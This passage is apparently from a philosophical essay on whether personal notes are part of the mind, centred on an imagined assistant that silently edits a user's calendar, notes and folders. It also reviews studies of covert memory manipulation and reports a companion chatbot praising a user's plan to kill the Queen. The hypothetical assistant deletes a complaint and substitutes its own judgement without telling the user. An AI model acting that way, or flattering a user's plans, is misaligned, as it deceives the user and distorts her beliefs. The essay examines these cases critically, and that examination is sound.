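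Clowes and colleagues give a similar example about desires. Someone gives up takeaway food, but an AI system that has learned her old habits keeps showing her offers and pictures of the dishes she is trying to avoid. The system's model of her accurately reflects her past habits but is out of date, and the reminders make it harder for her to change.

### When the notes and the brain disagree

All this assumes that Ana keeps the information only in the store, but often she has it in memory too. She typed "3 pm" herself on Monday, so after the edit she may well still remember 3 pm when her calendar shows 4 pm.

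In *Patrolling the mind's boundaries*, Daniel Weiskopf uses conflicts like this to argue against the extended mind. His character Waldo has a patchy memory and writes some things down. Waldo has written in his notebook that the museum is on 53rd Street. He later learns that it has been torn down, and happens to remember this without recording it. An ordinary person who learned this would stop believing that the museum was on 53rd Street and that its café made a good latte. Waldo's notebook doesn't change, so if its entries are beliefs, he believes both that the museum is on 53rd Street and that it no longer exists.

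Weiskopf thinks it is better to say that the entries aren't beliefs. When someone learns something new, their related beliefs normally change without much effort, which he calls informational integration. We rely on it when we predict what people will think after hearing news. If we know only that Waldo believes both things, we can't tell where he will go.

If Ana always checks her phone before leaving for a meeting, she will arrive at four, but if a colleague asks her about the time while her phone is charging, she will say three. We can reasonably say she believes one thing for some purposes and another for others, and Clark and Chalmers allow that the right answer may depend on the context in which someone asks. People with ordinary memories do this too. For example, a man can know that his office has moved and still drive to the old building.

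A silent edit changes less when Ana remembers the original well, because she may notice the mismatch and ask about it. A faint memory protects her much less. If she half remembers trouble over a bill but finds nothing about it in the merged note, she may decide she was thinking of another contractor. The edit has then changed a belief in her head as well as the note, and anyone can accept that, whether or not they think Otto's notebook is part of his mind.

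### Believing without remembering

Remembering something takes more than believing it. If Ana completely forgets a dinner and a friend then describes it to her, she may believe every detail without remembering any of it. A common explanation, which goes back to a 1966 paper by C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher, is that remembering requires the right sort of causal link between the past experience and what the person now recalls. Ana's beliefs about the dinner are accurate, but they aren't memories because they come from her friend's description rather than her own experience.

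*Extended and Constructive Remembering* argues that Martin and Deutscher's causal analysis is compatible with remembering that is spread over other people and external resources. If so, the causal link between an experience and remembering it might run through a notebook, from Ana's seeing the invoice in March, to her writing the line, to her reading it again in October. Deleting the line would then break the link.

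Suppose the assistant later puts the line back. If it restores the line from a backup, the text still depends on what Ana wrote, and there is a good case that the link is intact. If it instead works out from old invoices that the contractor charged too much, and happens to write the same four words, Ana regains the same belief about the same event, but the belief no longer comes from her own record of it. She would be relearning that he overcharged her while thinking she remembered it.

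A paraphrase falls somewhere in between. Human memory doesn't keep experiences word for word, so a note shouldn't have to either. A paraphrase like "Billed us too much in the spring" probably keeps the note's link to Ana's experience. If the assistant adds an amount from the invoice that Ana never noticed, part of the sentence is her memory and part is new information, and nothing on the screen shows which is which.

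The 4 pm meeting is a simpler case. Ana can't remember that the meeting is at four, because she never learned it, but on the dispositional reading she still believes it. This difference may partly explain why the historical reading is appealing. Whether something counts as a memory does depend on its history, and it is easy to apply the same requirement to belief, where it fits less well.

Michaelian would go further and deny that external memory is memory. Biological memory helps people imagine and plan for the future as well as keep records of the past, and he argues that external stores perform a different function. On his view, the assistant could remove a source of the user's beliefs about March by changing the note, but it could not remove a memory of March because the note never contained one.

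### Brains also edit without asking

Parity could be used to defend the assistant. Ana's brain lets a phone number fade or blends two similar holidays without her permission. Clark writes of the "underground reorganizations, interpolations, and creative mergers" of biological memory, and adds that recall changes with a person's mood, her goals and what she has learned since. If none of that is tampering, perhaps an assistant that merges two notes overnight isn't tampering either.

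Weiskopf excludes notebooks from the mind, but his reason for doing so gives the reply some support. He argues that notebooks are inert, whereas beliefs change, and sometimes disappear, even while they are in storage. He allows that a notebook could pass his test if its owner went through every page and updated each entry to fit what he had just learned, even if this was slow and deliberate. He thought hardly anyone would do that work, but an assistant could do it every night. So the editing that looked like interference with Ana's beliefs might be what allows her notes to hold beliefs at all.

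However, the assistant currently updates Ana's calendar to match the organizer's messages, not what Ana believes. If a colleague tells her at lunch that the meeting is off, the calendar will still show it at four. When the organizer's message arrives overnight, the calendar changes to match something she hasn't heard. Weiskopf describes integration among a single person's beliefs, involving information that she herself takes to be relevant. His example of a device that would qualify is a memory unit continuously connected to the brain of its owner, Wanda, so that a change in either reaches the other.

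Ownership doesn't settle whether a well-connected assistant differs from a brain. A company built the assistant and can alter it, while Ana's forgetting is her own. But if a company made an implant that did the work of a damaged part of her brain, the implant's operations could still be her thinking. And if a seizure wiped out her memory of last week, we would call it damage even though it happened inside her own head.

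The purpose of the process matters more. Sterelny's point about cooperation applies here, since an assistant's maker has separate interests it could pursue at Ana's expense, while the parts of her brain do not. In an example from Robert Clowes, retold by Osler, a version of Otto keeps his favourite places in New York in a cloud app. The provider changes the free plan and replaces his list with a general top ten. He goes on following the list, and visits places that suit the company. But a secret change can be tampering even when it is well meant, as it would be if a surgeon secretly removed a patient's painful memory out of kindness.

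Perhaps tampering means bypassing the person's own reasons. In *Mental Integrity, Neurotechnology, and Extended Mind Thesis*, Buller (2025) says that people's alarm about brain technology rests on the common assumption that persuasion depends on a person's rational autonomy to succeed, while direct intervention in the brain does not. The same distinction could apply to edits such as the one to the contractor's note. If Ana had read that he had refunded the money, and the assistant dropped the line for that reason, the edit would follow from something she knew and might well have acted on herself. If it dropped the line because the merged note was getting long, the edit would have nothing to do with what she thinks of him.

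But forgetting often has nothing to do with a person's reasons either. Ana might have forgotten the overcharging because she hadn't thought about it for months. If changing her memory without regard to her reasons were enough for tampering, ordinary forgetting would count too.

If a disk failure had corrupted Ana's note and erased the line about March, her loss would have been much like forgetting. The assistant's edit is different because the assistant removed the line based on an assessment of what it said and how much it mattered. Ana wrote the line so that she would haggle next time, and an assessment she took no part in replaced hers. Ordinary forgetting involves no rival assessment, or at least none that anyone else has designed.

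This test gives different results for her three edits, though it doesn't settle whether any of them wrongs her. The new meeting time follows from a rule she chose, so it is fairly close to ordinary updating, even though she hasn't learned the fact that prompted it. The missing line doesn't follow from anything she knew or asked for. The result for the folder depends on why the assistant moved it. If she always archives finished projects and this one was finished, the assistant did what she would have done. But if she had kept the folder out of the archive because she still owed a report, the assistant replaced her judgement about the project with a worse one.

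### False beliefs with two sources

So far the assistant has acted while Ana slept. Over weeks, she will also act on what it leaves for her, and it will then work from what she writes. Osler's account covers errors that develop in this way, between a person and an AI system. People usually say that a chatbot hallucinates when it produces something false. Osler argues that people can also hallucinate with a chatbot, when they rely on it to help them remember or make sense of their lives and that shared process goes wrong. She uses "hallucination" and "delusion" loosely, for memories and beliefs that do not match reality, whether or not the person is ill.

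In some of Osler's cases, the AI system introduces the error. She imagines an Otto who relies on a chatbot's record of their past conversations and asks it to remind him of his favourite places in New York. Along with real places, it lists the Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art, which doesn't exist. It might also show him a generated picture of himself there. He then spends the day looking for somewhere he "remembers". Osler locates the false memory in the process that includes both Otto and the chatbot, because he wouldn't have it without the chatbot, and the chatbot's output becomes remembering only when he takes it up.

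In other cases the error starts with the person. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail in the grounds of Windsor Castle, where he had come with a loaded crossbow to kill the Queen. He believed he was a Sith assassin, a villain from *Star Wars*, and for weeks he had been discussing his plans with a chatbot companion called Sarai, which replied that it was impressed and that his plan was wise. Clinicians judged that he was suffering from psychosis. Osler thinks Sarai was both a tool for working out his ideas and something like another person who confirmed them. She suggests, while saying this is speculation, that the confirmation may have helped lead him to act on his delusion, since people with delusions often don't.

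Silent edits don't involve the conversation that makes Chail's case so striking, but the merged note could lead to a milder version of it. Ana might read the note, find no complaint and hire the contractor again. Afterwards she writes "no problems with him before" in a new note, and the assistant uses both notes to write a summary that reads "reliable, clean record". When a colleague asks about him the next year, Ana recommends him warmly. She and the assistant have both contributed to her false belief, because the assistant left out the complaint, Ana concluded from the gap that there had been no problems, and the assistant repeated her conclusion to her as a fact.

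Ana's confirmation may be harder to doubt than Chail's because it seems to come from herself, while his came from something that seemed to be someone else. Her two notes and the summary agree, and she can't tell from any of them that they all depend on one missing line.

Osler rightly says that readers who reject her framework can still accept much of this. Ana ends up with a false belief in her own head whether or not the theory of extended minds is true. But if the theory is true and the line in the old note was part of what she believed, the trouble began months earlier, when she lost a true belief about the contractor on the night of the merge.

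## What happens when people's external memory is secretly changed?

Ana is imaginary, but psychologists at the University of Waterloo in Canada have tested on a small scale whether real people notice when someone changes their notes. *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation* (Risko, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) describes three experiments in which the researchers secretly changed computer files that people had typed less than a minute earlier. People rarely noticed the change.

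### The extra word

In the first experiment, 72 students listened to lists of roughly 20 unrelated words, one every four seconds, and typed each word into a text file. A researcher behind a partition then switched off the student's screen, and the student counted backwards aloud in sevens for 30 seconds. When the screen came back on, the student wrote the words on paper and could consult the file while doing so. Beside each word, they wrote a percentage showing how confident they were that it had been on the list.

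Nothing unusual happened with the first three lists, so the students had some reason to trust their files. While they counted after the fourth list, the researcher typed an extra word into the file, at the top for half the students and in the middle for the rest.

All 72 students copied out the extra word. Their average confidence in it was 79% when it was in the middle of the list and 46% when it was at the top, compared with 89% for the words they had heard. Position alone explains part of that gap, because students were also less sure of a real word at the top (70%).

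Nineteen of the students copied out the extra word and then gave it a confidence of 0%. Risko and colleagues suggest that they may have used the file to decide what to write and their own memory to decide how confident to be, or may have thought they were supposed to copy whatever was there. The students lost nothing by writing one more word, so the copying alone is poor evidence that all 72 believed the word had been on the list. If we count confidence above 50% as belief, 86% of the students with the word in the middle believed it had been on the list, as did 47% of those with the word at the top.

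The researchers then asked increasingly pointed questions. When they asked whether anything had stood out in the last list, 36% of the students with the word at the top and 8% of those with it in the middle showed full knowledge of the insertion. Finally, they admitted that they might have added a word and asked the students to pick it out. Only 53% of the first group and 28% of the second did so correctly, compared with about 5% expected from guessing. Anyone who answered wrongly had picked a word they had heard and typed themselves.

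The third experiment, with 120 students, removed the copying. The students, who still had their files, saw one word at a time on the screen and rated it on a four-point scale from definitely not on the list to definitely on it. About 78% of the students accepted the extra word, mostly with the highest rating. Overall, the students accepted 98% of the real words. The extra word's position no longer made a clear difference.

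Most of these students came close to meeting the condition of automatic endorsement, but even some who accepted the extra word may have hesitated. Students took about 1.6 seconds to say yes to the extra word when it was in the middle of the list, while other students took 1.1 seconds to say yes to a real word in the same place.

### From the file into the head

The second and third experiments ended with a surprise test. After the final list, the students did some more counting and then had to say, without their files, whether various words had been on that list. The table gives the percentage of times they said yes.

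| Type of word | Experiment 2 (40 students) | Experiment 3 (120 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Really on the final list | 66% | 70% |
| Added by the researchers | 60% | 45% if added in the middle, 50% if at the top |
| On the third list | 40% | 35% |
| On the first list | 16% | 18% |
| Completely new | 2.5% | 4% |

In the second experiment, the students could not reliably tell the extra word from the real ones. In the third they did better, but nearly half still thought they had heard the extra word. Students who had accepted the word with the file in front of them were about twice as likely as the others to accept it later (54% against 26%).

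The comparison with new words makes the effect look larger than it is. The students had never come across the new words, but they had read the extra word about a minute earlier, and in the second experiment they had copied it out by hand, so it would have felt familiar anyway. The words from the third list are a fairer comparison because the students had heard and typed those too, though for a different list. They accepted the extra word more often than the third-list words in both experiments, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

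Some students may therefore have remembered reading the word and thought they had heard it. A similar mistake could cause trouble for Ana. If her assistant added "agreed to a 10% discount" to her meeting notes, she might read the line and later remember the client agreeing to the discount. Restoring the original note might then leave that memory unchanged.

Risko and colleagues compare their results with a 2016 eyewitness study by Cochran and colleagues, which is closer to Ana's situation in some ways. People watched a crime, answered questions about it and, for example, picked the culprit out of a line-up. Later they saw a doctored version of their own report, in which they had supposedly chosen a different face, and the changes influenced what they reported afterwards. The delays were much longer than in the word experiments, and the event was more like real life. False memories seem to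 have been less common, although the two studies measured them differently. The witnesses also had no reason to expect to need their reports again, whereas people who save something usually plan to go back to it.

### Why people miss it

People who expect to keep a list tend to learn it less well, so they remember less to check the file against. They may also make more mistakes. In one experiment in *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading*, people who expected to keep their list but then lost it gave an average of 2.60 wrong words, compared with 1.15 for people who knew they would not have it. There were too few wrong words for a statistical test, so this difference is only suggestive.

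Risko and colleagues add that people know they forget what they write down. If someone finds a word in her own file and doesn't remember typing it, she can reasonably assume she forgot, and she is usually right. Ana has likewise forgotten most of what is in her notes, so an unfamiliar line gives her little reason to suspect that someone else wrote it.

The evidence that people can become harder to fool comes from *On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation* (Pereira, Kelly and colleagues, 2021). One experiment tested whether learning the list properly helps. The researchers recruited 160 people online and gave them three lists with the file available as usual. Before the fourth list, they told half of the participants that they would not get the file back, but everyone got it back with an extra word in the middle.

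Of the people who had expected to have the file, 66% included the extra word when they recalled the list, compared with 44% of those who had expected not to have it. When the researchers asked them to pick out the added word, 54% of the first group and 75% of the second got it right. Having to remember the list seems to have protected people, but Pereira and colleagues raise another possible explanation. People who had just been told they wouldn't get their file back may have become suspicious of the researchers when they did.

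### Telling people that it has happened before

The other two experiments tested the effect of telling people about an earlier change. In the first, the researchers added a word to the fourth list of each of 32 students, and 94% accepted it. The researchers then told the students what they had done and asked whether they had noticed. Only 19% said yes. The researchers added another word to the fifth list, and 72% of the students accepted it, even though they now knew that the file could be tampered with.

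This experiment had no comparison group, so the fall from 94% to 72% might have happened anyway with practice. Nearly every word in the test was also genuine, so students may have got into the habit of saying yes. The second experiment dealt with both problems. Only half of its 160 participants heard about the first insertion, and everyone had to type out the words they remembered, leaving out any they thought had not been on the list.

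Among people who heard about the first insertion, acceptance of the extra word fell from 78% on the fourth list to 41% on the fifth. Among those who heard nothing, it fell from 65% to 58%. The notice probably had less effect than these figures suggest. The researchers had treated the two groups identically up to the end of the fourth list, so the gap between 78% and 65% was probably chance, and some of the steep fall may have been chance as well. On the fifth list alone, the groups differed by 17 percentage points. The planned analysis did find that the notice reduced acceptance, so the effect seems real, but about four in ten people still accepted the extra word just after hearing about the first insertion.

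The notice didn't make people reject everything in the file. They still typed out about 90% of the real words and said they relied on the file about as much as the other group did. This matters for assistants because a user who stopped trusting her calendar altogether would lose most of its benefit.

However, people who are suspicious by temperament may also reject genuine entries. People who caught the first extra word had left out more real words on the three lists before it than people who missed it. In the second experiment, they had typed out 80% of the real words, compared with 93% for those who missed the extra word. Some of the people who caught it may have been reluctant to accept anything they didn't remember. If Ana treated her calendar like this, she would miss some real appointments as well as avoiding some false ones.

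People are also poor judges of whether they noticed a change. In the group that was told about the insertion, 40% said they had spotted the word, but 78% had just typed it out as genuine, so at least 18% did both. Some of them may have briefly doubted the word and typed it anyway. Users' claims that they would have noticed an assistant's edits are therefore not good evidence that the edits are harmless.

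### Photographs and text changed by AI

A human researcher made the changes in the Waterloo laboratory, and software made them in the online versions. No known study has tested what people remember or believe after an AI assistant silently edits their own notes. The closest studies are about photographs and about text that people write with an AI system.

In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) gave 200 people two minutes to look through 24 photographs. The participants then played Pac-Man for two minutes before seeing the set again. Depending on the group, the pictures were unchanged, edited with AI in half the cases, turned into five-second AI-generated videos, or both edited and turned into videos. Some edits changed a woman's expression, one removed signs of melting ice, and another added a stop sign. The researchers then asked about details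 of the original pictures.

People who saw the unedited pictures twice misremembered about 2.3 of the 12 pictures that the researchers had edited for other groups. Those shown edited pictures misremembered about 3.8, and those shown videos made from edited pictures misremembered about 4.6, roughly double the first group's number. The videos also made people somewhat more confident in their mistakes. An altered record can therefore distort memory even when someone saw the original only minutes before.

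These edits were only partly silent. All the second-round pictures were labelled as enhanced, so participants knew they were seeing filtered versions, but not what had changed. Every group saw the label, so there is no way to tell whether it helped. The photographs were also not their own, so participants had no experience of the wedding or the street to check them against. But the paper describes a more familiar case, in which a phone's camera automatically removes bystanders from a picture and doesn't keep the original. The owner might later use that picture to remember who was there.

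In *I'm happy even though it's not real* (Wu, van den Hoven and colleagues, 2026), 12 participants used an AI tool to edit personal pictures from about one, five and ten years earlier. They cared more about whether a picture matched how the day had felt than about whether it was accurate. They changed backgrounds quite freely, but objected to edits that touched a person's identity, especially the face. The researchers conclude that editing could enrich the experience of remembering, but also risked losing information and shifting what people recalled. They didn't test anyone's memory. The participants also chose every edit and could stop where they wanted, which people can't do when a photo app edits their pictures on its own.

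People may later lose track of which ideas were their own, even in a text they worked on themselves. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants came up with ideas and wrote them up, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Later, they had to say whether they had come up with each idea on their own. They were right less often after using AI, and least often when they and the AI had each done part of the work. Nothing in the experiment was changed secretly. If people can forget that an idea came from an AI even though they knew it at the time, Ana has little chance of working out that it was her assistant who tagged someone as a "difficult client".

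Showing Ana each edit before making it may not be enough, because a study of political opinions suggests that people approve AI-written text rather easily. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs giving their views on political questions. An AI model then wrote its own version from the person's numerical rating, bullet points or full paragraph, and the person could edit it until it reflected their opinion. They edited it only 23% of the time, mostly in small ways, and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases. In about half of those cases, they said it expressed their opinion better.

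Other people then read both versions without knowing which was which. They judged the writers of the AI versions to be more confident, by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, and more extreme in their views, by about 4.5 points. Most of the writers had said they wouldn't want AI to make them seem more extreme. In a follow-up study, the researchers warned people about such effects before they edited the text and again before they chose a version, but the warnings didn't reliably change either decision.

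That seems to conflict with the Waterloo results, where a notice did help, but the notices and the tasks differed. Pereira and colleagues told people about a particular change to their own file, and there was a definite wrong answer to catch. The writers got a general warning about what AI tends to do, and a paragraph has no clear point at which a firm opinion becomes slightly too firm. An assistant could make either kind of edit, since a wrong meeting time is like the extra word, while "hesitant about price" is more like the paragraph.

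Röttger and colleagues measured what readers thought of the writers, but not whether the writers' own opinions changed afterwards. There is some evidence that they can. *Reactive Writers* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which biased writing assistants shifted people's own attitudes as well as what they wrote, often without their noticing. It also describes how people who write with such an assistant spend less time searching their memories for something to say and more time reacting to its suggestions. In these cases people see the suggestions as they write, so the influence doesn't depend on a change to anything they have stored.

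The witness interviews in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) bear on what happens after an edit, although they didn't involve stored records either. In one exchange, a chatbot interviewing a witness to a robbery confirmed that the robbers had come by car, when they had come on foot, and explained why this detail was important. The chatbot produced more false memories than other ways of questioning, and the paper suggests that such confirmation may be part of the reason. An assistant that summarizes Ana's mistaken "no problems with him before" as "clean record" confirms a mistake in a similar way, but in writing and perhaps months later.

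### How far the results apply to real notes

The word lists were almost meaningless. One list that Pereira and colleagues used begins "shoulder, lunchtime, tree, colour", and nobody could have worked out from those words whether "kale" belonged with them. Ana's notes are about people and events she knows, so she would notice if a line appeared saying that the contractor had worked for her for free.

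Most edits by an assistant would be much more plausible than that, and for those edits the experiments may be a reasonable guide. Risko and colleagues suspect that people accepted the extra word partly because the other words on the list were also unrelated to each other. If the list were all words about sleep, they would expect "apple" to stand out, but they would expect many people to miss an added word about sleep. A language model is good at writing lines that fit in with what is already there.

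The short delays probably made the changes easier to catch. Ana might not open a note for months, and by then she would remember less of the original. She has also had years to learn to trust her notes, while the students had only three lists. On the other hand, the students had nothing to lose by accepting a wrong word, and they had to save every word. Risko and colleagues think people who choose what to save might be more alert to changes. Ana might also read her note on the contractor more carefully if she were about to pay him a large sum.

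The exact percentages deserve little weight. Each person saw only one or two extra words, so a few unusual reactions could shift an average a lot. Risko and colleagues added a word to the middle of a list in almost the same way in their first two experiments, but average confidence in the added word was 79% in one and 50% in the other.

A bigger gap is that all the Waterloo experiments added something, while the edit likely to harm Ana most removed something. An extra word on the screen may look strange, but people can notice a missing line only if they remember it or look for it. The photograph study did include removals, and people made mistakes about those pictures, but the researchers asked them about each missing detail. Nobody is likely to ask Ana whether her note used to contain a complaint. It seems reasonable to expect people to miss deletions even more often than insertions, though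 these experiments didn't test that.

The results also can't settle whether a file is part of someone's mind. They don't depend on Risko and colleagues' description of memory as "distributed" over a person and a computer, though that description may sound like support for the extended-mind thesis. A defender of the thesis could say that the researchers changed what the students remembered when they typed in the extra word. On the rival scaffolding view, which treats records as supports for the mind and not as parts of it, the researchers changed a file and the students formed a false belief when they read it. Both accounts predict the same copied words, confidence ratings and later mistakes.

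Questioning the students before they saw the file again wouldn't help decide between the two views. A student busy counting backwards would presumably not have mentioned the extra word, and a supporter of the scaffolding view would conclude that she didn't yet believe it had been on the list. A defender of the extended-mind thesis could agree, because the screen was off and so the file didn't meet the availability condition. If the researchers had turned the screen back on and let her look, she would have read the word, and both sides would then agree about what she believed.

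## What if the notes are only tools and no part of the mind?

Experiments like those at Waterloo fit both the extended-mind thesis and the scaffolding view, so we have to choose between them by argument. Nearly everyone in the dispute agrees that people like Ana depend heavily on their notes. Critics deny, for several distinct reasons, that this makes the notes part of those people's minds.

### Bishops and pizza

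Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa accuse defenders of the extended mind thesis of the coupling-constitution fallacy, which is to infer that one thing is part of another because the two interact closely. A nerve interacts closely with the muscle it controls, but it isn't part of the muscle. So even if Otto consults his notebook all day, it doesn't follow that the notebook is part of his mind.

Zed Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, explain the distinction with a game of chess. The board and pieces are part of the game, while the pizza that the players eat only affects how they play. If someone moves a bishop while both players are out of the room, the game changes immediately, but if someone takes the pizza, the game stays the same until a hungry player makes a bad move. Much of the disagreement about Ana is over whether what her assistant changed was part of her mind, as the bishop is part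 of the game, or only something that affects her thinking, as the pizza affects the players.

Adams and Maher think the accusation doesn't apply to Clark and Chalmers' argument. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does the same job as a stored memory, which would be part of his mind, and not because he interacts with it so much. The close interaction matters because the notebook couldn't do that job without it. John Haugeland made a similar argument about driving from Berkeley to San Jose. He picked the right road and stayed on it to the end, so the road did for him what a memorized route would do for someone else.

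This reply seems right, but Adams and Maher admit that it leaves open what distinguishes the notebook from a bungee cord. A jumper and his cord are tightly coupled too, but none of his thinking happens in the cord.

The answer may depend partly on whether a person uses writing to think or only to record what she already knows. A mathematician who writes "2 + 2 = 4" has already done the sum in her head, but when she multiplies two eight-digit numbers on paper, she relies on the positions of the digits to get the answer. Ana's files contain both kinds of writing. If she puts her mother's birthday in the calendar but could never forget it, the entry only records what she already knows. But without the line "overcharged us in March", she has nothing to go on when she decides whether to haggle.

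Adams and Aizawa also argue that written words have the wrong kind of meaning to be part of a mind. The words "53rd Street" mean what they do because English speakers use them that way. Philosophers call this derived content. Inga's memory of the museum doesn't depend on a convention like that for its meaning. Adams and Aizawa think that cognition needs underived content, and that such content seems to occur only in brains.

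Clark doubts that the distinction is clear, but answers the objection anyway. He points out that people can reason about sets by picturing overlapping circles. Only convention makes the overlap stand for shared members, yet the picture is still part of their thinking. He also imagines Martians who store images of printed words in their brains and read them back later, and thinks nobody would exclude those images from the Martians' minds. The objection loses most of its force because, as Clark notes, Adams and Aizawa themselves concede that it is unclear how far every cognitive state must involve underived content.

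Derived content still matters for Ana, but for a more practical reason. Her notes are in ordinary English, so anything that can write English can add a line that she will understand and mistake for her own. The assistant doesn't need to know how her brain stores appointments. A private shorthand would protect her a little, at least until the assistant had seen enough of it to copy it.

### Does the scaffolding view explain enough?

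The extended cognition thesis may be unnecessary even if its defenders have reasoned correctly. Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, argues that the scaffolding view already explains what people do with notebooks. On that view, thinking relies on the surroundings much more than psychologists used to suppose. For example, if a friend is the only other living thing in a room, a person can find her by quickly looking for signs of life, without comparing every object with a detailed mental picture of her. The room makes the task easier without being part of anyone's mind. If both views explain the same behaviour, Rupert thinks we should keep the one that changes less of what we already believe.

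He also warns against moving too easily from one view to the other, because something can help explain a process without being part of it. A historian can't fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy in the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion. Similarly, we may need to know about Ana's notes to understand how she thinks, but the notes could still be outside her mind.

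The notes still matter on the scaffolding view. Rupert discusses Daniel Dennett's example of elderly people who can look after themselves at home but not in an institution. Their homes are full of landmarks and reminders that keep their habits going. Dennett says that moving them separates them from large parts of their minds. Rupert agrees that losing the reminders explains why they can't cope, but he thinks this gives no reason to add that the reminders were part of their minds. On either view, they can no longer take care of themselves after the move. Ana's folders may be a bit like those reminders, and if the assistant moves one, she could lose the ability to do something she could do before.

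Some philosophers think the extended-mind thesis would pay for itself in better science. *Extended cognition*, an encyclopedia article, describes the argument that psychological theories would be more unified and fruitful if they treated outside resources as part of cognition. Rupert's evidence about memory is aimed at this hope. He gives three examples of how human memory differs from a notebook:

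- People who have learned a list of married couples find it harder to learn a new list in which everyone has divorced and married someone else. The old pairs get in the way. If they write both lists down, they can look up the new pairs at once.
- People remember a pair of words such as "cow" and "ball" better if they make up a sentence connecting them than if they read one that somebody else wrote. With a notebook open in front of them, it would make no difference who wrote the sentence.
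- People keep track of a long conversation as it goes along. Someone who tried to do this on paper, flicking back through the pages before every reply, would make conversation impossible.

The first difference matters for silent edits because a file is easier to overwrite than a memory. If Ana had memorized the meeting time as three, she might have trouble replacing it with four, and the old time might come back to her on Thursday. After the assistant's edit, her calendar shows four with no trace of three.

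Popple (2026), in *The Write Kind of Memory*, adds that people remember some things more confidently than others. But in Otto's notebook, an entry about a lunch five years ago looks as certain as the museum's address. Ana can record her doubt by writing "I think he overcharged us", but an assistant that shortened the line to "overcharged us" would remove that doubt.

Rupert accepts that someone might build an external store that behaved more like human memory. But he points out that effects like interference are unavoidable in our heads and optional everywhere else, and he takes this as a sign that human memory and external stores are different kinds of thing.

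Clark replies that he and Chalmers never claimed that the processes were alike in detail. They use a coarser idea of belief, which requires only that the person typically trusts the information and that it guides her choices in roughly the usual way. An alien who never confused old lists with new ones would still have beliefs. Rupert thinks that a category this broad would explain very little.

Rupert seems to be right about memory as psychologists study it, but his evidence does less damage to the claim about belief. A woman who learned every list perfectly the first time would have a very strange memory, but she would still believe that the people on them were married. So the experiments count more against saying that Ana remembers with her calendar than against saying that she believes what is in it. To answer the argument from economy, defenders still have to show that we lose something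 by calling Inga's stored address a belief and Otto's a tool.

### Too many beliefs

Rupert's other argument is about phone numbers. Suppose that Otto can always ring directory assistance, often does, and trusts whatever number the operator gives him. This seems to meet the conditions of constancy, availability and automatic endorsement. Yet it would be absurd to say that he therefore has a belief about what each listed person's number is, for everyone listed in the country.

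Requiring prior endorsement would solve the problem, because Otto has never considered most of these numbers. But endorsement is a conscious act, and consciousness is presumably in the head. If nothing outside the head can become a belief until something inside approves it, it seems natural to call the notebook a tool used by a mind inside the head, which is the scaffolding view. Rupert concedes that one could consistently require endorsement and still hold that minds extend beyond the head, but he sees little reason left to do so.

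Clark rejects a similar argument by Keith Butler, who says that the brain always makes the final decision. If only the frontal lobes made the final decision, Clark answers, we wouldn't conclude that the rest of the brain was outside the mind. Most of what a person knows never makes decisions, but it is still part of who she is.

Rupert considers whether it is enough that the person caused the record to exist. He imagines someone who creates an enormous database by pressing one key, perhaps by starting a program that gathers data from the internet. She caused the whole database to exist but has read none of it. This was an unusual case in 2004, but Ana could now ask her assistant for a note on every firm her clients deal with and have hundreds of new pages by the afternoon.

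The dispositional reading, which earlier seemed the better account of belief, doesn't require prior endorsement, so it needs another way to deal with the phone numbers. Constancy excludes most of those hundreds of pages because Ana would never open them. It helps less if she gets into the habit of asking the assistant everything, and it answers from her own notes and from the web in the same window. She may then rely on and trust the web as much as her notes.

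A defender could say that this is like asking a well-informed colleague. Ana believes the assistant will have the answer, asks it, and then forms a belief from the reply. That seems fair, but it also applies to her own notes if she only reaches them by asking. Ana may be like Otto when she opens her calendar and reads it, but when she asks "When's my meeting?" and waits for a reply, she is closer to Otto phoning the operator. Reaching notes through an assistant may therefore weaken the case that they are part of a person's mind, even if it makes them easier to use.

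In *The Narrow Mind*, Gertler imagines Elsa, who wants to be rid of some unpleasant beliefs. Elsa mistakes a demon for a virtuous creature and gives it full permission to decide what she believes. From then on, the demon produces her conscious beliefs. Gertler argues that this arrangement meets all four conditions, with Elsa's permission serving as prior endorsement, so the demon should count as part of her mind. But if Elsa read Descartes and began to wonder whether a demon was controlling her thoughts, she would surely be wondering about something outside herself.

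Elsa's permission is an extreme version of Ana's instruction to keep the calendar up to date, but the demon corresponds to the assistant, not the calendar. A defender can say that the planted beliefs are Elsa's and the demon is somebody else, just as a surgeon could change Inga's memory without becoming part of her mind. The case shows that permission to change someone's beliefs doesn't make whoever changes them part of her, and defenders can accept that.

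Gertler also imagines that Otto shares his notebook with his twin Ingo. Each trusts the other's entries as much as his own, and neither can tell who wrote what. If the notebook holds beliefs, a single entry is a belief of both men. One edit to a document that Ana shares with her colleagues could then change several people's beliefs at once. Gertler finds this hard to reconcile with the idea that each of us has special access to our own beliefs, since Ingo can look up Otto's as easily as Otto can. Clark replies that exclusive access is just how biological memory happens to work. If scientists found a way for one person to access another's memories, he argues, those memories would still belong to the other person.

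Her solution treats Otto and Inga alike but draws the boundary of the mind much further in. On her view, neither Otto's notebook nor the stored beliefs in his head are, strictly speaking, part of his mind, because only occurrent states are. She points out that the notebook affects where Otto walks only through what he consciously believes after reading it. If Twin Otto misread "51st" as "53rd", he would walk to 53rd Street.

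Clark and Chalmers objected that a view like this reduces a person to a bundle of passing thoughts. Gertler replies by comparing the thoughts to cars from one factory, which belong together because of where they were made, though the factory isn't a car. Similarly, one lasting body could unify a person's thoughts by producing them all, without its stored states being part of her mind in the strict sense.

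On this view, an assistant that silently edits Ana's notes while she is in dreamless sleep can't change her mind in the strict sense, but neither can a surgeon who removes everything she has ever learned. The surgeon only changes what she will be able to think when she wakes up. Most people would probably rather accept that Otto's notebook is part of his mind than accept this. To say that the surgeon changes Ana's mind overnight and the assistant doesn't, we need to identify some difference between her brain and her notes.

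### Can an assistant keep the notes up to date?

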